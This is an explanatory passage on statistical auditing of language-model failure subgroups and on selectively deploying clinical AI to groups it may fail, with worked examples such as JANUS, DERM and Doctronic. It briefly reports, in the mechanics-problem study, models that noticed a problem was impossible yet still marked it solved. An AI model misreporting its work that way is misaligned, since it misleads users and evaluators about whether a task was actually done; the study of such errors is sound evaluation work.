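Repantis and colleagues first tried JANUS on questions whose difficulty they controlled. They gave Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 linked tables and asked it for a renewal code. In the easy version, one table linked each project directly to its code. In the hard version, the model had to look up the project's vendor, then the vendor's subsidiary, then the subsidiary's code. The researchers also varied four other features and listed five combinations as extra properties. The model answered 102 of 160 questions correctly, and JANUS confirmed six patterns.

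| Property | Error rate with it | Error rate without it | Discovery gap | Holdout gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long chain (three lookups) | 65.0% | 7.5% | +67 | +48 |
| Long chain, and the question names a staff badge instead of a project | 72.5% | 24.2% | +55 | +42 |
| Long chain, staff badge and confusingly similar rows | 70.0% | 31.4% | +44 | +34 |
| Long chain and confusingly similar rows | 62.5% | 27.5% | +27 | +42 |
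| Long chain and tables written as running text | 57.5% | 29.2% | +27 | +30 |
| Needed rows near the ends of the tables | 22.5% | 50.0% | −25 | −30 |

The first five rows of the table all involve long chains, so they are one finding. Similar rows did not make long chains harder. The counts imply that the model failed on 62.5% of long-chain questions with similar rows and 67.5% of those without. The combination of long chains and similar rows passed because two-thirds of the comparison questions had short chains. In several errors, the model returned the vendor's or subsidiary's key, as if it had stopped partway along the chain.

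This audit shows that JANUS can recover a very large effect that the researchers had built in. The lower error rate for rows near the ends of the tables is less certain. When the researchers split the same answers in 200 other ways, JANUS confirmed the long-chain pattern in all 200 splits but the row-position pattern in only 144. The repeated splits reuse the same answers, so they are not a replication.

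The researchers then audited the model on two public benchmarks. On MuSiQue, where each answer combines facts from several paragraphs, the model got 84 of 150 questions right, and JANUS tested seven properties. On LongBench v2, a multiple-choice benchmark about long documents, the model got 56 of 115 shorter questions right, and JANUS tested 41 properties. No property on either benchmark passed even the discovery stage.

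By contrast, a search program called SliceLine found groups within the same LongBench answers that had error rates of 85% to 93%, compared with 51% overall. These groups combined several properties, so JANUS did not test exactly the same ones. But a developer who saw only SliceLine's output could easily have mistaken the highest error rates among many combinations for evidence of a serious weakness.

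### False alarms compared with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is a standard way to control the false discovery rate, and needs no decoys. The auditor calculates a P value for each property, which is the share of all possible shuffles of its labels that give a gap at least as large as the real one. The auditor sorts the P values from smallest to largest and finds the largest r for which

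$$p_{(r)} \le \frac{q\,r}{L},$$

where q is the target rate, then keeps the r properties with the smallest P values. With ten properties and a 10% target, the limits are 1% for the smallest P value, 2% for the next, and so on. In the invented audit, the three largest gaps have P values of about 0.1%, 0.9% and 2%, so this procedure keeps the same three properties as JANUS.

It also kept the same six properties as JANUS in the controlled audit and none on the benchmarks. To compare false alarms, Repantis and colleagues shuffled the model's errors 50,000 times, so any pattern either method found was false. They applied the same holdout check to both methods. The table gives the share of simulations with at least one false pattern.

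| Audit | Properties | Decoys | JANUS: after discovery | JANUS: confirmed | Benjamini–Hochberg: after discovery | Benjamini–Hochberg: confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled | 10 | 200 | 11.0% | 3.3% | 5.4% | 1.4% |
| MuSiQue | 7 | 100 | 9.9% | 2.6% | 6.6% | 1.6% |
| LongBench v2 | 41 | 100 | 23.0% | 8.5% | 4.6% | 1.4% |

JANUS did worst on LongBench because it had few decoys for the number of properties. If no pattern is real, the largest of the 141 gaps is about equally likely to belong to any of the 41 properties or 100 decoys. One of the properties therefore has the largest gap about 29% of the time, and it passes because no decoy has a gap as large. The simulated figure is lower, probably because many of the properties overlap. Using 1,000 decoys reduced the chance of confirming a false pattern on LongBench from about 8% to 3.7%.

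Repantis and colleagues do not claim JANUS is better than the standard procedure. For a fixed list of yes/no properties, their results give an auditor no reason to prefer decoys.

### Why "none confirmed" is not clearance

In the researchers' simulations, audits of these sizes rarely confirmed a real 10-point gap. The table shows how often they confirmed gaps of this and other sizes when the error rate on examples without the property was 40%.

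| Audit size | Real gap of 5 points | 10 points | 15 points | Gap confirmed about 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled (80 discovery, 80 holdout) | 0.9% | 3.3% | 8.7% | 36–37 points |
| MuSiQue (75 and 75) | 1.0% | 3.7% | 9.7% | 36–37 points |
| LongBench v2 (55 and 60) | 0.4% | 1.5% | 3.8% | 46–47 points |

A group on which the model errs 55% of the time instead of 40% would thus go undetected more than nine times in ten. The benchmark audits provide evidence against very large gaps in the properties tested, but almost none against smaller gaps that would still matter to users. JANUS also cannot find a failure subgroup that isn't on the list.

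More data would help confirm only some of these gaps. A real 15-point gap would need about 280 holdout questions to pass the holdout check 80% of the time, even before allowing for the discovery stage. A real 10-point gap passes only about half the time however many questions there are, because the observed gap is as likely to fall below the 10-point threshold as above it. For smaller gaps, a larger holdout set makes confirmation less likely. To rule out a problem in a group, an auditor needs a confidence interval that excludes any gap large enough to matter.

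As with chiseling, most reported patterns can be false even when the false-alarm rate is low. If half of all audits like the LongBench one contained a single real 15-point gap and the other half contained none, JANUS would confirm the real gap in 3.8% of the audits that had one and a false pattern in about 8.5% of those that had none. Most confirmed patterns would then be false.

### How testing a model differs from testing patients

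An auditor can ask a model the same question again, or change one property of the question and leave the rest alone, but a doctor can't do either with a patient. In the controlled audit, Repantis and colleagues varied one property by choosing which questions had long chains, which makes the audit closer to a randomised trial than to a search through hospital records.

Confirmation is also harder because a language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so it may answer a question correctly once and wrongly the next time. The JANUS audits used one answer per question.

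The grader can also be wrong. Some audits check for an exact code or letter, but open-ended answers often require another language model as the grader. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (Broadwater and Broadwater, 2026) compared an automated grader with one of the paper's authors on 200 answers to safety prompts, and the two agreed on 80%. The grader missed 24% of the answers the person counted as failures, and the paper's other figures imply that it flagged about 16% of those the person accepted. With those error rates, a real 15-point gap in failure rates would appear as about 9 points, too small for JANUS to confirm.

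Grading errors can create false patterns too. If a grader unfairly penalises long answers, it will do so in both the discovery and holdout sets, so the false pattern will pass the holdout check. Wrong answer keys have the same effect. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (Yang and Wang, 2026) cites an audit that revised almost half of the items in Humanity's Last Exam, a widely used benchmark.

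A model may also have seen benchmark questions during training. MuSiQue dates from 2022, three years before Claude Haiku 4.5. If a model has memorised questions of some kinds, those kinds will look easy in both the discovery and holdout sets, but new questions of the same kinds may be harder. An auditor can avoid this by writing or generating new questions.

### Finding rare failures by asking again

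Broadwater and Broadwater studied prompts that seem safe because the model has answered them only a few times. If a prompt produces a harmful answer 2% of the time, there is about a 90% chance that five answers will all be harmless, and about a 95% chance that 150 answers will include at least one harmful one. Getting 150 answers to every prompt is expensive, so they tried to predict which prompts needed that many.

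The researchers used 5,694 prompts from AIRBench, a safety benchmark, and two small models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3n E4B. Each model answered every prompt five times. A program learned from these answers how a prompt's wording and meaning related to failure, then ranked the prompts that had not failed. It scored each prompt using only results from prompts with a different intent. The researchers then checked the ranking against 150 new answers to each prompt, which the program had not used.

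| | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3n E4B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts with no failure in five answers | 4,923 | 5,610 |
| Of these, failed at least once in 150 new answers | 790 (16.0%) | 214 (3.8%) |
| Failed in the highest-ranked tenth | 201 of 493 (40.8%) | 40 of 561 (7.1%) |
| Share of the newly found failing prompts in that tenth | 25.4% | 18.7% |

With the same number of follow-up answers, a tester using the ranking would find about two and a half times as many failing Qwen prompts as one selecting prompts at random. But about three-quarters of the failing Qwen prompts were outside the top tenth, and Broadwater and Broadwater warn that a low score does not establish safety. A much simpler rule, ranking prompts by their similarity to earlier failures, did nearly as well on Qwen (2.4 times random selection).

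Grading errors matter more when one failure in 150 answers is enough to count a prompt as failing. If the grader wrongly flagged one acceptable answer in 1,000, a prompt that never produced a harmful answer would still have a 14% chance of at least one flag. The grader's false-alarm rate on Gemma must have been below 1 in 1,000, since only 3.8% of its prompts had any flag, but some of the Qwen failures could be grading errors. Having people read the flagged answers would show which ones are.

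The check used new answers to prompts from the same benchmark. It shows that the ranking carries over to prompts with other intents, but not that the ranking would work on ordinary users' questions.

### A frozen risk score on new questions

In *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a locked score on questions from a different source. The score predicts when rewording a multiple-choice question will change a model's answer from correct to wrong. It combines three measurements: how strongly the model favored the correct answer before the rewording, how far the rewording shifts the model's internal state at one layer, and how much that shift grows over the next few layers.

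The researchers fitted the score on rewordings of questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark, then froze it and applied it to ReClor, a set of logical-reasoning questions. Qwen3-32B failed on 15 of 604 new rewordings. The score ranked a rewording that caused a failure above one that did not 93% of the time. Ranking by the model's original preference for the correct answer alone did so 96% of the time. With 15 failures, that difference could easily be due to chance, but the test gave no evidence that the two internal measurements helped.

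The predicted probabilities did not transfer well to the rewordings. They averaged 10%, but only 2.5% of the rewordings failed. A developer could use the score to decide which questions to test first, but a rule such as "send the question to a person if the risk exceeds 10%" would flag far too many questions.

Hu and colleagues then replaced the growth measurement with the size of the shift at the later layer, which raised Qwen's figure on ReClor to 0.98. They fitted the new version only on MMLU but devised it after seeing the ReClor result, so the improvement needed a new test. They froze both versions before running them on Gemma 4 31B. The figures there were 0.93 and 0.97, but the confidence interval for the difference included zero.

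In another test, a program used the score to search for risky rewordings of 241 MMLU questions the researchers had not used before. The program had no access to the model's answers to these rewordings. The model failed on 20.0% of the rewordings the program chose and 2.5% of low-risk comparison rewordings. This confirms that the score can find fragile questions, at least within the benchmark it was trained on.

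These failures depended heavily on the order of the answer options. In a later experiment with new ReClor questions, the researchers presented the options in four orders. Of 32 rewordings that caused a failure, 28 did so in only one order and none in all four. An auditor who tests a reworded question in only one order could therefore miss a failure, or blame the rewording for a failure that disappears when the options are reordered.

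### Systems that search for failures automatically

*PROBELLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated system that starts from benchmark questions and uses a language model to write new ones. It focuses more on questions whose variants have often caused errors, but also tries neglected topics. It then groups the failures by subject and type of mistake. A language model describes each group, comparing some failures with similar questions that the model being tested answered correctly.

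Huang and colleagues asked people to review the questions, the grading, the groups and the descriptions, and also checked whether different settings produced similar groups. The ratings were high, but none of these checks measures the target model's error rate on new questions that fit a group's description. A group of 12 failures can be coherent even if the model gets most questions of that kind right. The overall error rates that ProbeLLM reports do not provide this measurement either, because the system is designed to find questions the model will fail.

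The reviewers judged about 94% of the reference answers correct, but the incorrect ones tend to show up as model failures. If 6% of the reference answers are wrong and a model fails 29% of the questions, up to about a fifth of its apparent failures could be correct answers marked wrong. Confirming a group would require testing its locked description on new questions, as for image classifiers.

In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) tested whether automated methods could find weaknesses the researchers already knew about. They used school mathematics problems labelled by the skill required and MMLU questions labelled by subject, and looked for groups in which a model got at least a third of the answers wrong. One method, which showed a language model all the wrong answers and asked what they had in common, came close to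 recovering these known groups, but a more elaborate method based on clustering did not.

### Do failure subgroups survive a new version?

A failure subgroup is confirmed for one version of a model, which the developer may replace within months. Huang and colleagues ran ProbeLLM on several generations of models. From GPT-3.5-turbo to GPT-5.2, the average error rate on ProbeLLM's questions fell from 75% to 29%, and the number of failure groups fell from 16 to 5. Across four Mistral models, the error rate fell from 81% to 57%, but the first and last models each had 16 groups. Only some groups resembled those found in earlier versions. But ProbeLLM wrote different questions for each model, so a group could disappear because the model improved or because the new questions didn't test for that failure.

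Yang and Wang wrote 30 pairs of mechanics problems and gave the same pairs to different models, which makes the comparison cleaner. Each pair has a solvable version and one that a single changed fact makes impossible. In the first round, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 rejected 7 of the 30 impossible problems, Opus 5 rejected 23 and Opus 5.5 rejected all 30. Yang and Wang report two comparisons in which a newer version of a model rejected more impossible problems than an older one, but only one of these differences reappeared when they reran the test.

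The kind of failure changed as well. When Opus 4.8 identified a flaw but still reported the problem as solved, it usually gave numbers for the impossible situation. Opus 5 and two other recent models got 12 impossible problems wrong between them. In 11 of the 12, the model pointed out the flaw, solved a corrected version and still marked the original as solved. A warning based on Opus 4.8 would have been right about the kind of problem but wrong about the mistake.

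The instructions also affected the result. Yang and Wang retested four models, letting them answer "flawed" instead of "cannot solve" and asking them to explain the defect. Three models rejected significantly more impossible problems, but three also solved fewer valid ones. The locked rule for a language model therefore has to include the instructions and the permitted answers.

Other evidence is more limited. *Feedback Friction* (2025) compared the questions that Llama 3.3 and two Llama 4 models got wrong. All three models missed 5 of the 14 competition mathematics problems that at least one of them missed. For five-digit multiplication, the overlap was below 1%, but all three models could be poor at multiplication and still get different problems wrong, so this does not show that the weakness disappeared between versions. In *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (2026), two smaller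 Qwen models showed a large gap between lists with even and odd numbers of items, while a larger Qwen model's gap was only 10 points. *IatroBench* (2026), which tests what models leave out of medical answers, found that one failure gap changed direction between GPT-4o and two GPT-5 versions, but describes its samples as too small to be reliable.

Variation between runs of the same model can be mistaken for a difference between versions. *Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks* (2026) ran a base model and a fine-tuned version three times each on the same 58 tasks and sorted their failures into nine kinds. For eight of the nine, the range across the base model's runs overlapped the range across the fine-tuned version's runs. An auditor who ran each version only once could have reported several failures as repaired or newly introduced when nothing had changed.

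The safest course is to retest each known failure subgroup when a new version of the model appears. This takes much less data than the original search because the auditor is checking one pattern named in advance. For example, with 40 new long-chain questions and 40 new short-chain ones, the auditor would have over 90% power to detect a gap half as large as the one Repantis and colleagues found in Claude Haiku 4.5. The questions should be new because the developer may have trained the new version on the old ones.

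## Withholding an AI system from a group it may fail

Collecting enough new data to test whether an AI system fails a particular subgroup can take months or years. Meanwhile, someone has to decide whether to keep using the system on that subgroup. One option is selective deployment, which means using a system for the groups in which it works well and withholding it from the others.

### The case for selective deployment

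In *The selective deployment of AI in healthcare*, Vandersluis and Savulescu (2024) consider a developer whose algorithm works poorly or unpredictably for patients who were scarce in its training data. The developer can delay the release until the algorithm works for everyone, release it for everyone now, or release it only for the groups it serves well. They argue for the third option when using the algorithm on the other patients would harm those patients.

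Vandersluis and Savulescu's simpler example is breast cancer, which affects about 100 women for every man. Researchers at the University of Cambridge used data from almost a million women to build a program that predicts how patients will fare on different treatments, and they left men out. Vandersluis and Savulescu think this was the right choice. Predictions for men would have rested on very little data, or on data from women, whose hormones and disease differ. The program helps women now, and men receive the same care as before, so withholding it would have harmed women without helping any man.

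Melanoma is a harder case because dark-skinned patients, who rarely get it, have also long suffered injustice in medicine. In 2021, Google released DermAssist, an app for identifying skin conditions, to people of all skin tones in Europe. In the published data behind its model, people with the darkest of six skin types supplied 46 of 16,530 training samples and one of 4,146 validation samples. Google said it had gathered more data before the launch, but there is no public data on how the app performs in use.

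Vandersluis and Savulescu therefore argue that if the app does dark-skinned patients more good than harm, Google should offer it to everyone and state its accuracy for each group. The app could benefit these patients even if it sent too many of them to specialists, as long as it got more of them treated in time. If it does them more harm than good, Google should withhold it from them, explain why and urgently collect more data, while health services make it easier for them to see a doctor.

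In both examples the problem is too little data, not the winner's curse. One validation sample can't show whether a model works on the darkest skin.

*Generalization* (Goetz, Seedat and colleagues, 2024) examines how to put selective deployment into practice, without advocating it. Vandersluis is an author of both papers. A developer can exclude patients whose data don't resemble the training data, or have software estimate the uncertainty of each prediction and send doubtful cases to a clinician. This could protect patients who don't belong to any listed group. But the software that picks out doubtful cases can fail on the same unusual patients as the model, so Goetz and colleagues want a person involved whenever the result directly affects a patient.

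Conformal prediction gives a range of answers that contains the right one a chosen share of the time. In its basic form, it guarantees this rate only on average across all patients. The ranges could contain the right answer for 90% of patients overall but only 50% of those in a group that makes up 5% of patients, if they do so for about 92% of everyone else.

### Objections and replies

Vandersluis and Savulescu raise several objections to their own proposal, including that people who are already worse off would get the benefits last. They reply that delaying access for light-skinned patients would leave one group worse off without helping the other. Following the philosopher Derek Parfit, they give extra weight, but not absolute priority, to benefits for the worse off. They would prioritize disadvantaged patients through data collection and better access to doctors.

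This reply works only if the excluded patients' care stays at least as good as before. A hospital that employs fewer dermatologists once software does most of the work could leave those patients waiting longer. Ordinary care may also already serve them badly. *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2025), by NICE, which advises England's National Health Service (NHS) on treatments and devices, records a claim of this kind from Skin Analytics, the maker of a skin-cancer program called DERM. The company says clinicians assess lesions less accurately in Black and Asian patients and more often put them on non-urgent lists, where the wait can be 12 months. The company has an interest in that argument, but it is right to compare the program with the care a group would otherwise get. A program can be less accurate in one group than in another and still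 be that group's best option.

A second objection is that selective deployment reduces the pressure to fix the model. A company that can sell a version for the majority, with a vague promise to extend it later, has less reason to collect data from everyone else. Vandersluis and Savulescu want regulators to check that the exclusion has a good scientific reason and that the company carries out a timely plan to end it. Governments could pay for the work where the market is too small. These conditions are sensible, but the case for selective deployment then depends on their being enforced.

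Excluding a group can also prevent researchers from collecting the data needed to include it later. Vandersluis and Savulescu accept that some groups may be too small for an algorithm ever to serve safely. For larger groups, this objection to exclusion is weaker, because a hospital can still collect data by running the program on patients without letting the result affect their care.

Selective deployment also requires staff or software to recognise who belongs to the group. If they can't, Vandersluis and Savulescu favour delaying the release for everyone. Failure subgroups found in images are especially difficult because people often misdescribe them. Johnson and colleagues warn that trying to fix a model for a wrongly described group may make it worse for others.

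### When to restrict before confirmation

Suppose a search flags a group of patients, and there is a 30% chance that the system truly fails on them. If the failure is real, leaving the system on causes 5 units of harm a week. If it isn't, switching the system off causes 1 unit of harm a week through lost benefit. Leaving the system on when it works for the group, or switching it off when it fails, causes no harm.

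| Decision | Failure is real (30%) | No failure (70%) | Expected cost per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the system on | 5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Switch it off | 0 | 1 | 0.7 |

The hospital should switch the system off for this group now and collect confirmation data afterwards. The two options cost the same when the probability of failure, p, satisfies

$$5p = 1 - p, \quad\text{so}\quad p = \tfrac{1}{6}.$$

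If the probability is below one in six (about 17%), the hospital should leave the system on. This threshold depends entirely on how bad each mistake is relative to the other. For a program that catches emergencies nobody else is watching for, wrongly switching it off might be five times as bad as wrongly leaving it on. The threshold would then be five in six, and the hospital would usually need confirmation before switching the program off.

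Any estimate of the probability that the system fails a flagged group has to account for the search that flagged it. Suppose the system truly fails 10 of 100 candidate groups, and the search flags eight of those 10 along with 18 of the other 90. The chance that the system fails a flagged group is then 8 in 26, or 31%. If a looser search flagged the same eight groups and 45 of the other 90, the chance would be 15%, and a flag would no longer justify a restriction.

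The same threshold applies if the hospital has never used the system on this group and is considering extending it, because the consequences of a wrong decision are the same. The hospital should approve the extension only if the chance of failure is below one in six. A 30% chance of failure is therefore too high to approve the extension without more data, though it is enough to justify restricting the system if the hospital already uses it on the group.

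Approvals can also be hard to undo, as suggested by the difficulty of running new placebo-controlled trials of Xigris after it was licensed. Suppose a wrong approval would last a year, and a ten-week study would show whether the system works. Approving now causes 260 units of harm if the system fails, and waiting loses 10 units of benefit if it works. The hospital should then approve without the study only if the chance of failure is below 10/270, or about 4%.

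A restriction that is right today can still lead to large losses if nobody follows it up. At 0.7 units a week, the expected loss over a year is about 36 units, all of it from the chance that the system was not failing the group. New data can prevent most of that loss, but only if the study is large enough. If a study has 80% power and a 5% false-alarm rate, a non-significant result lowers the probability of failure from 30% to 8%, and the hospital should lift the restriction. With 50% power, the same result lowers it only to 18%, which is still above the threshold. For a classifier whose error rate might be 15% instead of 10%, 80% power requires roughly 250 new cases and 50% power roughly 100.

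### Running the system silently

In silent running, or shadow mode, the system processes real cases as they arrive, but the people making decisions don't see its output. *The silent trial* (2022) describes such a test of a model that predicts which infants with a swollen kidney have a blockage. During development, the chance that the model ranked an infant with a blockage above one without was 0.90. On new patients it was 0.50, no better than guessing. The researchers found that the infants' ages, the side of the blocked kidney and the image format had all changed. After they corrected for this, the figure was between 0.85 and 0.91 in two further silent datasets. They had used the first silent dataset to make the correction, so they needed the later ones to confirm that it worked.

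An NHS evaluation of software that reads chest X-rays, described in *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, also began in shadow mode. Neither project tested a system on a group for which a hospital had withdrawn it, but the method would be the same. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* recommends using the silent phase of a locked model to assess its performance in subgroups and how often patients differ from those it was built for.

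Silent running can't show how doctors would respond to the output, and it can leave some outcomes unknown. If the program flags a lesion as possible cancer after a doctor has dismissed it, and nobody follows the patient up, nobody will learn whether it was cancer. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* cites a 2026 review by Tikhomirov and colleagues that found no formal guidance for silent evaluation of AI in healthcare.

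### Supervised use: DERM and darker skin

DERM analyses close-up photographs of skin lesions from patients referred urgently for suspected cancer. If it labels a lesion benign, the patient can leave the urgent pathway without a dermatologist looking at the image. In May 2025 NICE allowed this use for three years while the company collects evidence, but recommended that a healthcare professional also review the case of every patient with black or brown skin.

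NICE imposed this condition because it had little data, not because anyone had shown that DERM fails. In one of the main studies no patients had black skin, and in another 1% did. Skin Analytics' recent data showed no missed cancers in people with the two darkest skin types, but the numbers were small. The company's *Deploying DERM in NHS Secondary Care* calls the restriction "cautious but understandable".

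A rough calculation supports NICE's caution. DERM assessed 85,955 lesions in the NHS between April 2020 and November 2023. About 6% of urgent referrals turn out to be skin cancer, and fewer than 0.5% of UK skin cancers are in Black and Asian people. At those rates, the lesions included at most about 26 cancers in Black and Asian patients. Even if DERM had caught all 26, its true miss rate in these patients could be as high as 11% (the upper limit of a one-sided 95% interval), compared with about 3% in the company's data overall. To rule out a miss rate above 5%, the company would need 59 such cancers with no misses.

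Skin Analytics sends patients with the two darkest skin types to a clinician if DERM would otherwise discharge them, and says they make up about 2% to 4% of patients. NICE puts the cost of a virtual review by NHS staff at £8.20, so the extra reviews would cost roughly £160 to £330 per 1,000 patients. That expense is so small compared with the harm of a missed melanoma that even a small chance that DERM fails these patients justifies the reviews.

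A second reader does not catch every error, particularly if clinicians are less accurate on darker skin. If DERM and the clinician both judge a lesion benign, it may never go for biopsy, so their shared error can stay hidden. NICE's *Evidence generation plan for artificial intelligence (AI) technologies* (2025) suggests the national cancer registry as one source of data. Linking the registry to DERM's records could reveal cancers diagnosed later.

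### Staged release: prescription renewals in Utah

In a staged release, the developer reduces human checking step by step as evidence accumulates. Utah is doing this with a program from the company Doctronic that renews existing prescriptions. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the program covers 191 common drugs. In the first phase, a clinician must authorise every renewal. In the second, the company will check 10% of cases, and in the third it will check a random sample.

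Published accounts differ on when full checking ends. Fortune (2026) reports that doctors must review the first 250 renewals in each category of medication. Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* describes real-time review for the first 250 patients and later review for the next 1,000.

Seven months after it started, the program was still in its first phase. Over the first five months, it recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. The doctors worked for Doctronic, so the state has begun an independent review. At about three months, the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents. The state's medical licensing board still called for the program's suspension in April, complaining that it had learned of the arrangement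 only after launch.

Utah's stages depend on overall experience with the program, so they may reveal little about small groups. A group of 2% of patients would contribute only about five of the first 250 cases. To test whether the program fails a suspected subgroup, the state would have to continue full checking until enough of that subgroup's members had used the program.

Doctors also judged that 31% of the program's refusals to renew were overly cautious, and one of Doctronic's founders said the company could tune the program to approve more. Doctors would need to review new cases before relaxing their checks on the tuned version.

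### Deciding in advance when a restriction ends

A temporary restriction needs a review date and a rule for lifting it, both set before the new data arrive. Otherwise a developer can stop collecting data when the results look good, and a cautious hospital can keep asking for more.

Suppose a classifier errs on 10% of cases generally, and a hospital considers 15% unacceptable. It could agree to test 250 new cases from the restricted group by a fixed date, with three possible results:

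- With 27 errors or fewer, it lifts the restriction. If the true error rate were 15%, so few errors would occur less than 5% of the time.
- With 34 errors or more, it keeps the restriction until the developer has repaired the system and tested the new version. If the true rate were 10%, so many errors would occur less than 5% of the time.
- With 28 to 33 errors, it keeps the restriction and collects a further set of cases whose size it has also fixed in advance.

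If the group's error rate really is 10%, this rule lifts the restriction at the first review about 70% of the time. The hospital should also decide what happens if the cases don't arrive by the deadline, because a developer with little to gain from a small group may never collect them.

NICE has set some of these terms for DERM. It checks each year that the company is collecting the data, can withdraw its recommendation if it is not, and will review the evidence after three years. In March 2026, NICE downgraded a general comparison of DERM with remote assessment by dermatologists from essential to supporting evidence, but data on the two darkest skin types remain essential for a positive recommendation. The plan does not specify how accurate DERM must be for the extra review to end, so the company and NICE could still disagree about whether the new data are good enough.

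### What the rules require

NICE's plan comes closest to requiring fresh data about a particular group before wider use, but it is guidance, not law. Neither the FDA's rules for cancer-prognosis software nor the EU's AI Act requires anyone to confirm a failure subgroup on fresh data before restricting a system or lifting a restriction. The documents cited here do not include any AI developer's own safety framework, so they don't show whether any developer has committed to such a rule.
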